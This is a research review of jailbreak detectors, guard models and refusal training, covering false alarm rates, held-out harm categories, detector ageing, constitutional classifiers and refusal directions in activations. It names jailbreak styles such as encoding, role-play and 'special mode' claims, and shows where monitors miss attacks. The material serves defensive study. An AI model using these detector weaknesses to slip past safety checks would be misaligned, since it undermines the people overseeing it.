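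One version of FrameShield uses the language model's last layer. Another takes whichever layer best separates 125 harmful prompts from 125 harmless ones, so it uses harmful examples a second time. Across eight language models, the first version classified between 58% and 82% of prompts correctly, and the second between 74% and 94%. When Farzam and colleagues tested FrameShield on categories of goal that they had left out of the reference data, average accuracy fell from 73% to 72% for the last layer and from 81% to 74% for the selected layer.

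The split between goal and framing is only partial. In one Llama 3 model, the framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing representation and the goal explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues kept some of this overlap on purpose because it may help detection. FrameShield may therefore be partly detecting harmful goals, so its success is not clear evidence that harmful requests have unusual framings.

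### Harmless but unusual requests

AdaptiveGuard was tested only on attacks and ordinary requests, so its results cannot show whether it responds to harm or to novelty. Yang and colleagues made 1,050 attack prompts with ten methods, such as encoding a request, translating it into a less common language or wrapping it in a role-play. The other 954 prompts were ordinary, both safe and unsafe. AdaptiveGuard caught 95.5% of the attacks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. But the test had no harmless questions that were encoded or written in Zulu, so a detector that flagged every strange-looking prompt would have done just as well.

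Jing and colleagues did run such tests, rewriting 218 harmless image-text pairs so that each had one of the features SelfGuard uses to detect attacks. SelfGuard's false alarm rate was 4% when image and text were loosely related, 7% for role-play and 18% for questions with alarming words. JailDAM, an earlier detector that also relies on a list of harmful concepts, flagged 82% of the questions with alarming words. In another test, with harmless questions that were longer, more complex or in a template, SelfGuard's false alarm rate was 20%. All of these questions were variations on the collection that also supplied the training data, so requests from real users might cause more false alarms.

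FrameShield's data includes harmless goals in elaborate settings, such as a novelist's request for a chapter in which colleagues work out how to get home from a bar without driving drunk. This makes the test more demanding, but Farzam and colleagues report accuracy and F1 (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) without a separate false alarm rate. Their weakest result was an accuracy of 58% and an F1 of 0.70 on a Llama 2 model. If half the test prompts were harmful, these figures imply that FrameShield flagged nearly all of the harmful prompts but also about 80% of the harmless ones, far more than the 5% its threshold was meant to allow.

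In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) find that detectors trained on a single class of normal data tend to confuse new kinds of harmless input with malicious ones, and so reject too much. T3's results partly support this. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that often trigger refusals, the two versions of T3 had false alarm rates of 22% and 25% at a catch rate of 95%. Several classifiers trained on labelled harm did worse, but one, a version of Llama Guard, did better, at 15%. On XSTest, another collection designed to reveal excessive refusals, T3's AUROCs were only 0.58 and 0.68.

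A different measure of unfamiliarity can reduce the problem. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure how close a prompt is to harmless reference prompts at each layer of a language model. They expect a harmless prompt to stay near other harmless prompts throughout, and a disguised attack to start near known harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. Their outlier detector learns only from the measurements for harmless prompts, although the method also has a small set of known harmful requests for reference.

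At a catch rate of 95% on a Llama 2 model, Zhang and colleagues report false alarm rates of 5% for ordinary prompts and 2% for harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. Alarming words therefore don't have to cause false alarms. But the cake question is unusual only in its vocabulary, so the result doesn't show how the detector would treat harmless requests that are unusual in other ways, such as a request for a knitting pattern in Latin verse.

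### What a flag means when harm is rare

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs. In real use, harmful requests are likely to be a small minority, which would make a flagged request much less likely to be harmful than in those tests. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and its detector flags 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 950 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

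| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flags are correct, which is less than 2%. If the chatbot refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = h × c ÷ (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

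Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. When h is very small, the result depends mostly on f. In this example, f would have to be below 0.1% for half the flags to be correct. T3's lowest published false alarm rate is 0.4%, for violations of workplace policies, and at that rate about one flag in five would be correct.

The formula also shows why AdaptiveGuard's 96.8% is a poor guide to real use. Slightly more than half of its test prompts were attacks. Its results imply a false alarm rate of about 3.5%, so if only 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

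### Closer inspection instead of refusal

The chatbot's developer can send flagged requests to a slower, more careful check by a stronger model or a person, instead of refusing them all. In the example, a flagged request is probably harmless, but it is about 19 times as likely to be harmful as the average request. The second check would cover only 5% of requests, and a false alarm would use some computing time and cause a short delay.

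If the second check also caught 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, and its errors were unrelated to the detector's, about 900 harmful and 2,500 harmless requests would remain flagged. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 2% to 27%, but the overall catch rate would fall to 90%. In practice the errors are probably related, since both checks might wrongly flag a question about a bomb-shaped cake.

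Ganguly and colleagues suggest a similar combination, but their typicality detector would reject clear outliers itself, and a model that can reason about the user's intent would judge only the requests near the boundary. This saves more computing, but a harmless request that is very unusual, such as one for a knitting pattern in Latin, would be rejected without a second check. Sending all outliers for inspection is fairer to users who make such requests.

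AdaptiveGuard uses its flags to update the model so that it blocks similar attacks in future. It typically needed only two updates to reach its best catch rate on a new kind of attack. However, Yang and colleagues tested this only with flagged prompts that really were attacks. If attacks are as rare as in the example, nearly all the flagged prompts will be harmless. Unless somebody checks them first, the model could learn to block harmless requests because they are unusual.

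Routing makes false alarms less serious, but it doesn't help catch harmful requests that look familiar. The detector in the example misses 50 harmful requests, and these never reach the second check. It would miss many more if most harmful requests were as ordinary in form as the one for a fake restaurant review. The second check also can't rely on unfamiliarity, because every request it receives is unfamiliar. To separate the harmful requests from the rest, it needs information about harm, whether from labelled examples, written rules or a language model's pretraining.

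## Do safety classifiers catch kinds of harm left out of their training?

Most safety classifiers learn about harm from labelled examples. A developer takes a pretrained language model, often a small one, and fine-tunes it on thousands of messages marked harmful or harmless. The harmful messages usually fall into categories such as violence, fraud and hate speech, and no collection covers every kind of harm. If the training set deals with weapons, drugs and hacking, the classifier may learn a general idea of harm that also covers forging ownership papers for a painting, or it may learn to recognise only those three topics.

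A held-out-category test can distinguish these possibilities. Researchers delete every training example of one kind of harm, train the classifier on the rest and measure how much of the missing kind it flags, compared with a classifier trained on everything. Ideally the test also includes harmless messages on the same subject, because a classifier could catch every request for help forging a painting by flagging all mentions of paintings.

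### Leaving out kinds of harm

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran a test of this kind on LEG, a classifier that labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words behind its decision. The version they tested builds on a pretrained language model with only 86 million parameters. They trained it on WildGuardMix, a public collection that assigns each harmful prompt to a topic, and then trained it again without four randomly chosen topics. Their results are F1 scores, which on a scale from 0 to 100 are:

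F1 = 100 × 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

WildGuardMix gives topics only to harmful prompts, so the test for each topic probably contains no harmless prompts and cannot produce false alarms. If so, the catch rate can be calculated from F1 alone, and the last two columns show it.

| Topic left out | F1, full training | F1, topic left out | Catch rate, full training | Catch rate, topic left out |
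|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100 | 97% | 100% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |

LEG did about as well without training examples of disinformation, fraud or violence as with them. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that it has learned general signs of unsafe behaviour, not just the vocabulary of each topic. They consider the copyright score reasonable for a topic LEG had never seen, but a catch rate of 45% would mean it missed more than half of the copyright prompts.

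The three topics LEG succeeded on were also less new to it than they sound. With disinformation removed, the training set still had a separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm. It also kept hate speech and cyberattacks, which have much in common with violence and fraud. Copyright had no similarly close match among the remaining topics. A request for the full text of a novel contains no threatening words, and it is harmless if the novel is out of copyright.

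LEG also depends heavily on particular words. When Islam and Surdeanu masked the three words that LEG rated most unsafe in each prompt, its F1 on WildGuardMix fell from 87 to 77. The F1 of a version trained and tested on another collection, AEGIS2.0, fell from 87 to 40. A word such as "kill" can appear in prompts on many topics, so a classifier may catch harmful prompts on a topic left out of its training through words it learned from other topics.

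This would be a problem if it caused many false alarms. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, the fully trained versions had false alarm rates of 5.6% for WildGuardMix and 40% for AEGIS2.0. Islam and Surdeanu don't report a false alarm rate for the version trained with topics missing.

### Leaving out styles of attack

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an older pretrained language model, leaving out one jailbreak strategy at a time instead of one kind of harm. They sorted about 1,500 jailbreak prompts by strategy, such as asking the model to play a character or claiming that a special mode suspends its rules, and combined them with 13,700 ordinary prompts.

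When one attack strategy was left out of training, the classifier caught between 92% and 100% of the attacks that used it, compared with 98% when it had trained on every strategy. The lowest figure was for prompts that give a moral argument for breaking the rules, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as the strategy least like the others. Three of the five strategies they tested involve claims of special privileges, so leaving out one of these still left two similar strategies in the training set.

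Some examples of the "missing" strategy probably remained in the training data too, because people had labelled only part of the collection by strategy and classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80% labelled the rest. Many of the attacks also mention the chatbot's own rules, ethics or developer, which gives a classifier a shared clue to look for. The high catch rates are therefore good evidence that a classifier can recognise a new variation on a familiar type of attack, but weak evidence that it can recognise new kinds of harm.

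### How detectors age

Attackers change their methods over time, so an unchanged detector can become less effective. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated between February and December 2023. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

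They then retrained the detector at regular intervals, using either correct labels from people or the detector's own labels. In the second case, the current detector labels all the new messages, and the next version trains on those labels as if they were correct. The table gives catch rates.

| First training period | Retraining | False alarm rate | Never retrained | Detector's own labels | Human labels |
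|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |

Starting from a month of human labels, the detector needed no more of them and could train on its own labels. It recognised most new attacks because they differed only slightly from older ones, and training on them helped it recognise the next slight change. With a poorer start or longer gaps between updates, most of the benefit disappeared. The detector's own labels cannot teach it to recognise the attacks it misses, because those go into the next training set labelled as harmless.

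The method failed on attacks of a completely new kind. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on attacks from two automated generators, neither of which appears in the dataset. Of the attacks that got a harmful answer, the detector caught only 10% from one generator and 14% from the other.

Even the slow ageing may be partly due to the data. Piet and colleagues built 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from 76 templates on one website and sampled them each day by popularity, so the same templates kept recurring. They drew the harmful questions for these templates from one pool for the whole period, so the test contains new attacks but no new kinds of harm. The test also assumes that attackers do not try to evade this particular detector.

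Piet and colleagues designed a second detector for unfamiliar attacks that ignores what a prompt looks like. If a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the detector replaces the harmful question in it with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. It flags the prompt if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, since this means the rest of the prompt can disable a model's refusals in general. This detector caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two automated methods. But it relies on ten known harmful questions and an existing classifier to recognise harmful answers, so it can find new attacks only if they are used for familiar harms.

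### New sources, formats and rules

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests guard models on data from sources left out of their training. Its benchmark, GuardZoo, combines 32,460 samples from nine public collections under 15 categories of harm, from hate speech and self-harm to cyberattacks and AI agents that violate policies. Three language models relabelled every sample, and people settled the 12,327 cases where the models' labels differed. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned several guard models on seven of the collections, then tested them on new samples from those seven and on the other two.

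| Guard model | F1, same sources | F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| RouteGuard, 8 billion | 91.5 | 66.3 |

Mo and colleagues built RouteGuard, which sends each conversation to one or more of five small classifiers that specialise in different kinds of harm. It was clearly better than the other models at identifying the category of harm in the new sources, but hardly better than Llama Guard 3 at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones.

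F1 falls when harm is rarer, even if the catch rate and the false alarm rate stay the same, and this explains part of the fall. The accuracy and F1 scores together imply that 15% to 24% of the samples from the new sources were harmful, compared with more than half of those from the old ones. But they also imply that the larger Qwen3Guard caught only about 23% to 35% of the new harmful samples, so it did get much worse.

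The categories and their definitions were the same for all nine collections, so the likely cause is differences in style and content. Fine-tuning may also have made the Qwen models less general. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest Qwen3Guard, without any training on GuardZoo, had F1 scores of 75 and 79 on the requests in the two held-out collections. Those scores are based on the original labels, so the comparison is only suggestive.

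Pham and colleagues studied changes in input format. A guard model normally reads a request or an answer, but an AI agent produces a long log of actions, and the harm may be in one of them. On ATBench, a collection of agent logs, Llama Guard 3 and two sizes of Qwen3Guard had F1 scores between 7 and 10 out of 100.

A modest amount of training closed much of this gap. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 examples from public safety collections and had a language model rewrite them as conversations and agent logs. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard to treat different versions of the same case alike. Its F1 on ATBench rose from 10 to 66, about the same as GPT-5.2's. Its scores on ordinary requests and answers changed by about one point at most.

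Guard models can also fail when a developer's rules differ from those they were trained on. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested several guard models on the policies of Roblox, an online gaming platform. These policies have 25 categories, including profanity, romantic content, political figures, requests for donations and attempts to direct users to other platforms. Of the 2,872 exchanges in the test, 892 broke a rule.

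Four guard models had an F1 below 30: Llama Guard 3 (3.5), WildGuard (15.1), NemoGuard (23.6) and BingoGuard (25.9). On BeaverTails, a standard collection of harmful and harmless answers, the same four scored between 70 and 86.

The unusual categories cannot fully explain the low score. About 400 of the 892 violations belong to familiar categories, such as terrorism, hate speech and illegal goods. With an F1 of 3.5, Llama Guard 3 caught at most about 50 violations in total, so it must have missed most of the familiar ones too. Roblox probably applies stricter standards within these categories, or the violations in this test are harder to recognise than those in the usual collections.

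### Why the results differ so much

Overlap between the held-out category and the remaining training data explains many of the good results. LEG worked without examples of violence because its training set still included hate speech and other related topics, and the BERT classifier worked without one claim of special privileges because its training set included others. The failures came when the training set had nothing closely related, as with copyright and the automated attacks. Leaving out a category therefore tests a classifier on a new kind of harm only to the extent that the category differs from those still in the training set.

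The classifier's pretrained model also matters. None of these tests removes a kind of harm from pretraining, so a classifier that has never seen a labelled example of fraud may still have read a great deal about it. Piet and colleagues' results suggest that this knowledge is most useful when the labels are out of date. They compared their usual detector with one based on TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the usual detector caught 99.8% and the TinyLlama one 99.7% when both were retrained on fresh human labels every week. Without retraining, the usual detector caught 98.0% and the TinyLlama one 93.5%.

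In some tests on datasets it was not trained on, LEG also did better when its underlying model was larger. When Islam and Surdeanu trained it on AEGIS2.0 and tested it on WildGuardMix, F1 rose from 70 to 76 to 79 as the underlying model grew from 22 million to 86 million to 304 million parameters. When they trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on AEGIS2.0, size made almost no difference. Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than their knowledge, so neither comparison isolates the effect of pretraining.

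When a company changes the definition of harm, a classifier cannot work out the new rules from a general understanding of harm. For example, a company might ban requests for donations, which are harmless on most websites. A guard model trained on public datasets may even have seen such requests labelled as acceptable, which would teach it to allow them. To enforce the ban, the model needs either examples of violations or a statement of the rule.

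### Describing harm instead of showing it

Some guard models take a written policy as input along with the message they classify, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the model. Pham and colleagues tested two such models, DynaGuard and PolicyGuard, and two general models on two collections that each have their own policies.

| Model | F1 on DynaBench | F1 on PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|
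| DynaGuard | 75.5 | 59.3 |
| PolicyGuard | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.2 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9 | 81.8 |

PolicyGuard's best result is on its own developers' benchmark. DynaGuard did no better than Llama Guard 3 on that benchmark, so learning to apply one set of policies doesn't guarantee success with another. GPT-5.2, a much larger general model, did well on both.

Nandwana and colleagues' results also suggest that a small model needs more than the rules. Their own guard model, Roblox Guard, has 8 billion parameters and receives the list of categories with each message. Its F1 on the Roblox test was 20.3 when they trained it only on public collections, and 79.6 when they added about 174,000 synthetic examples. To make these examples, they gave a language model the policy and had it write requests that might lead a chatbot to violate it. Other models answered the requests and judged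 whether the answers were violations.

The rise to 79.6 shows that a written policy can be turned into effective training data. It is not evidence that the model can handle unseen harms, because the synthetic examples covered the same policy as the test. GPT-4o scored 66.3 without this training, so a large model's general knowledge can apparently replace many of the examples.

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether a guard model can detect that its list of harms is incomplete. The model classifies text and images using a list of harm categories in its prompt. During training, they randomly removed categories from the list. When the correct category was missing, they rewarded the model for detecting this, and rewarded it further for suggesting a name close in meaning to that of the missing category.

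In tests with half the categories removed, ProGuard's larger version had F1 scores between 57 and 68 for recognising that a harm fell outside the listed categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 15 and 43, because it tended to assign such harms to the categories it was given. Suggesting a name for the harm was much harder. The larger ProGuard averaged between 6 and 33 out of 100, depending on the collection, and Gemini between 4 and 36.

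But Yu and colleagues removed categories from the list, not from the training data. ProGuard was trained on many examples of the kinds of harm in its own list, all labelled unsafe. It therefore learned to detect when a policy is missing a category, which is useful to whoever maintains the policy, but the results don't show that it would recognise a kind of harm without training on labelled examples of it.

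### Constitutional classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turns written rules into training examples. The rules, which they call a constitution, list both forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, obtaining restricted chemicals is forbidden, while explaining school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals is permitted. The classifiers are built in several steps:

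- A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category in the constitution, and then harmful and harmless answers to them.
- Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known styles of attack.
- A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
- Anthropic adds a large pool of ordinary harmless messages and fine-tunes two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers.

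After each token the chatbot writes, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the chatbot if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its safety classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would work on nearly all of ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. This version also refused too many harmless requests. A later version, for chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of attacks held out from its training, while the chatbot alone blocked 14%. It increased refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%.

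The held-out attacks were new ways of asking about a subject that the constitution covers, so the result is strong evidence that the classifier protects against new attacks in a known area of harm. It doesn't show whether a classifier for chemical weapons would also catch requests about a different area, such as financial fraud. Anthropic's solution for a new area is to add it to the constitution and generate new examples, which is much quicker than collecting them from users but still requires someone to think of the area first.

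The classifiers train on many negative examples, which combine the constitution's rules with details supplied by the model that wrote the examples. A rule against purifying restricted chemicals doesn't explain how anyone would ask about purification or what a useful answer would contain. The generator must have learned this in its own training, just as the word "truck" in the CLIP experiments was useful only because the model had already learned what it meant.

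If a developer filtered chemistry out of the generator's pretraining data, the generator would probably write vague or wrong examples, and a classifier trained on them would be weaker. Sharma and colleagues did not test this. The protected chatbot could still lack knowledge of chemistry, since a different model can write the examples.

Sharma and colleagues found the list of permitted content essential for limiting over-refusal, because harmless questions about chemistry show the classifier where the forbidden area ends. A description of harm alone would not determine that boundary, just as examples of harm alone do not in learning theory.

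### Can a separate filter ever be reliable?

A guard model usually has far less computing power than the chatbot it protects, so it may not understand a disguised request that the chatbot can follow. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that some mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. It shows that such models can exist, but doesn't establish that current chatbots are among them.

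Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with external filters alone and need access to its internal workings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version of Anthropic's system that has such access. It uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the chatbot's internal activations, which takes little extra computation because the chatbot produces those activations anyway. The probe checks every exchange and selects which ones go to a separate classifier, and the final decision uses both scores.

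Each system's threshold was set so that it refused 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. At these thresholds, the probe alone was nearly as hard to defeat as small separate classifiers, and the combination needed less compute and was more robust. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the available examples did not improve it. This may be because the chatbot's activations already differ between harmful and harmless exchanges, so the probe needs relatively few labels to find the difference.

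## How far does refusal training spread?

A safety classifier only has to recognise a harmful request, while a chatbot also has to decline it. Refusal training cannot include examples of every kind of harm, so developers hope that models will also refuse harmful requests of kinds they were not trained on. A model that learns to refuse requests for help with harassment might also refuse to help with chemical weapons, but it might start refusing harmless questions too.

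### Refusals before refusal training

Some models decline harmful requests before any refusal training. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models. They wrote each request as the start of a conversation between a user and an assistant, and let the model continue it. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions of the same models.

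The base models may have refused because their pretraining data included a chatbot's refusals. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations online since its release in November 2022, and some have ended up in pretraining data. Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals sounded like a chatbot's. Critics also doubted that these two were trained only on ordinary internet text. Qwen 2's developers had used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining data, so they might have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, which could make the model less likely to give a harmful answer.

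The third model, LLaMA 1, is a better test because its pretraining data dates from before ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and in some it said only that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", which can express inability as well as disapproval. Pythia, another model with a public training set, refused only 13% of the requests. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every request, though in some answers it said only that it was unable to help.

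Chatbot transcripts therefore probably explain the style of the newer models' refusals, but not why base models refuse at all. Base models learned to continue ordinary writing, in which people often turn down requests like these. The character in the prompt also matters. One participant in the debate suggested that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

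### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token of a prompt at each layer. Researchers can average the activations for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. If adding this difference to the activations for another prompt changes the model's behaviour, the difference has a causal role.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single refusal signal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. A shared signal would help explain why refusal spreads, since training on any one kind of harm could strengthen the response to others. The signal may produce refusals without representing harm, however.

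Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request and slightly later, after the markers that end the user's turn. They focused on the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the first point, the activations for these requests grouped by harm, so a harmful request looked like other harmful requests even if the model went on to answer it. At the second point, they grouped by whether the model would answer or refuse.

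This could also mean that the model had changed its assessment of the harm by the second point. To check, Zhao and colleagues showed the model harmless requests and asked whether each could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harm signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal signal generally left it at "No", although either signal could make the model refuse a harmless request that a user made directly. Because chatbots often begin with "Certainly" when they agree to help, a signal that only produced refusals would push the model away from that word.

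*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that the harm signal varies more across categories of harm than the refusal signal does. Refusal training might therefore spread easily to a new kind of request through the shared refusal signal, provided the model represents that request as harmful.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, examined how much the categories have in common. For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. One pair, for example, asks for a plan to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. They computed a harm signal v for each category and a general harm signal from pairs of all kinds, then removed the general part from each category's signal:

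category residual = v − (v · g) g

Here g is the general signal scaled to length 1. If each signal had two numbers instead of thousands, a category signal of (3, 4) and a general signal of (1, 0) would leave a residual of (0, 4).

Park and colleagues added these residuals to the activations for harmless prompts in three models. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made harmless prompts seem much more harmful to all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the other five, including fraud and malware, had little or none. The residuals for fraud and malware seem to represent mainly the topic, with most of the harm in the general part of the signal. This suggests that training on other harms could transfer fairly well to fraud and malware, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

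The link from harm to refusal was less consistent. In the Qwen model, the residual for hate and harassment raised the share of prompts that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made it refuse only 1% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised the share called harmful by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%. Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so their signals describe harms that the models already handled correctly.

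Models also differ in what triggers a refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models and finds that refusal depends on a harm signal in two of them, although the evidence for one of the two is only correlational. In a third model, refusal depends on broader moral content, and the fourth could fit either description. A result about how refusal spreads in one model may therefore not hold for another.

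### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe can show that a model's activations contain enough information to separate two groups of prompts. Other evidence is needed to establish what that information is about and whether it affects the model's refusals.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, trained a linear readout to sort harmful prompts into ten categories from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations at the last token of the prompt. On 982 new prompts, the AUROC averaged 0.937 across the categories, ranging from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. When they shuffled the labels, it fell to 0.497, about the level of guessing.

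This is good evidence that the model distinguishes these topics, but all the prompts were harmful, so the result doesn't show whether the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A readout that detected any mention of guns would do well on the weapons category, but it would also flag a question about a gun safety course. Vocabulary probably accounts for much of the result, because the average AUROC was already 0.903 after the first of the model's 28 layers, when the model had done little more than encode the words.

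Harmful prompts are harder to detect when they are paired with harmless prompts about the same topic. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites an experiment in which the AUROC of probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on such pairs. It also cites a readout of activations that did no better than a method based on the words in the prompt. It concludes that probes for harm detect no more than the model's own refusals do at the same false alarm rate. Zhao and colleagues got a more encouraging result by using the harm signal as a detector. On harmful requests that a Qwen model had complied with, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Internal signals may therefore be most useful for harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

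A model may fail to refuse a request even when its activations contain a real signal of harm. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) separately measures how easily a probe can detect harm and how strongly the activations support a refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a probe reading activations at the end of a request can still detect harm in models that have become less likely to refuse, though it is less reliable on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Researchers therefore have to test a model's behaviour to find out whether it will refuse a new kind of harm.

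### Training on one kind of harm

Earlier research had shown that training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can make it behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for the opposite effect, in which training a model to behave well in one narrow task makes it behave well in many others.

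They first fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on ordinary instructions to produce a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has had no refusal training. To create the safety examples, they collected this model's answers to harmful requests. A much larger model then criticised and rewrote each answer in line with a constitution, which here means a list of ten ethical principles. They wrote four constitutions:

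- The consequentialist one judges actions by their results.
- The deontological one is based on duties and forbids certain acts whatever the results.
- The virtue ethics one asks the assistant to develop honesty, justice and good judgement.
- The subordinate one tells the assistant to serve humans and leave ultimate goals to them.

For each constitution, they trained a broad model on 500 helpful answers and 500 safety examples covering many kinds of harm. They also trained two narrow models, one whose 500 safety examples all concerned harassment and one whose 500 all concerned illegal acts. Two AI judges checked that the harassment examples contained nothing about chemical or biological harm, and that the examples of illegal acts contained no misinformation.

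Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the models' answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of them. After broad training, the rate was 4.4% to 15.8%, depending on the constitution. It was 9.5% to 19.4% after training on illegal acts alone, and 18.5% to 35.8% after training on harassment alone. The table gives the rates for the two kinds of harm that the judges had screened out of the narrow training sets.

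| Constitution | Chemical and biological: broad training | Chemical and biological: harassment only | Misinformation: broad training | Misinformation: illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 13.8% | 31.9% | 5.2% | 24.4% |
| Deontological | 7.6% | 36.7% | 3.0% | 15.2% |
| Virtue ethics | 8.6% | 44.3% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 10.5% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 28.9% |
| None (helpful-only model) | 97.6% | 97.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% |

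Refusal spread widely to kinds of harm not covered in training. Training on harassment alone achieved 60% to 78% of the reduction in harmful chemical and biological answers that broad training achieved. For misinformation, training on illegal acts alone achieved 78% to 93% of the reduction from broad training. But after training on harassment alone, models still gave harmful answers to a third or more of requests about chemical and biological harm. That is far from safe, so examples of the specific harm made a large difference.

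The chemical and biological category also seems to include milder requests than its name suggests. One test prompt printed by Del Pinal and colleagues is a question about where to buy party drugs. They left copyright out of the test because even the broad models did badly on it. Copyright was also the topic on which the safety classifier LEG did worst without training examples, so including it might have made the average less impressive.

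HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The 500 helpful answers in each training set make total refusal unlikely, but the benchmark can't measure how many harmless chemistry questions the models started to refuse.

The safety examples may also have helped refusal spread because they gave reasons. When a user asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, for example, the rewritten answers appealed to dignity, honesty or the good of the team. Those reasons apply to many other harms, whereas a bare "I can't help with that" gives the model no principle to generalise. Del Pinal and colleagues did not train a comparison model on bare refusals, so we can't tell from their results how much the reasons contributed.

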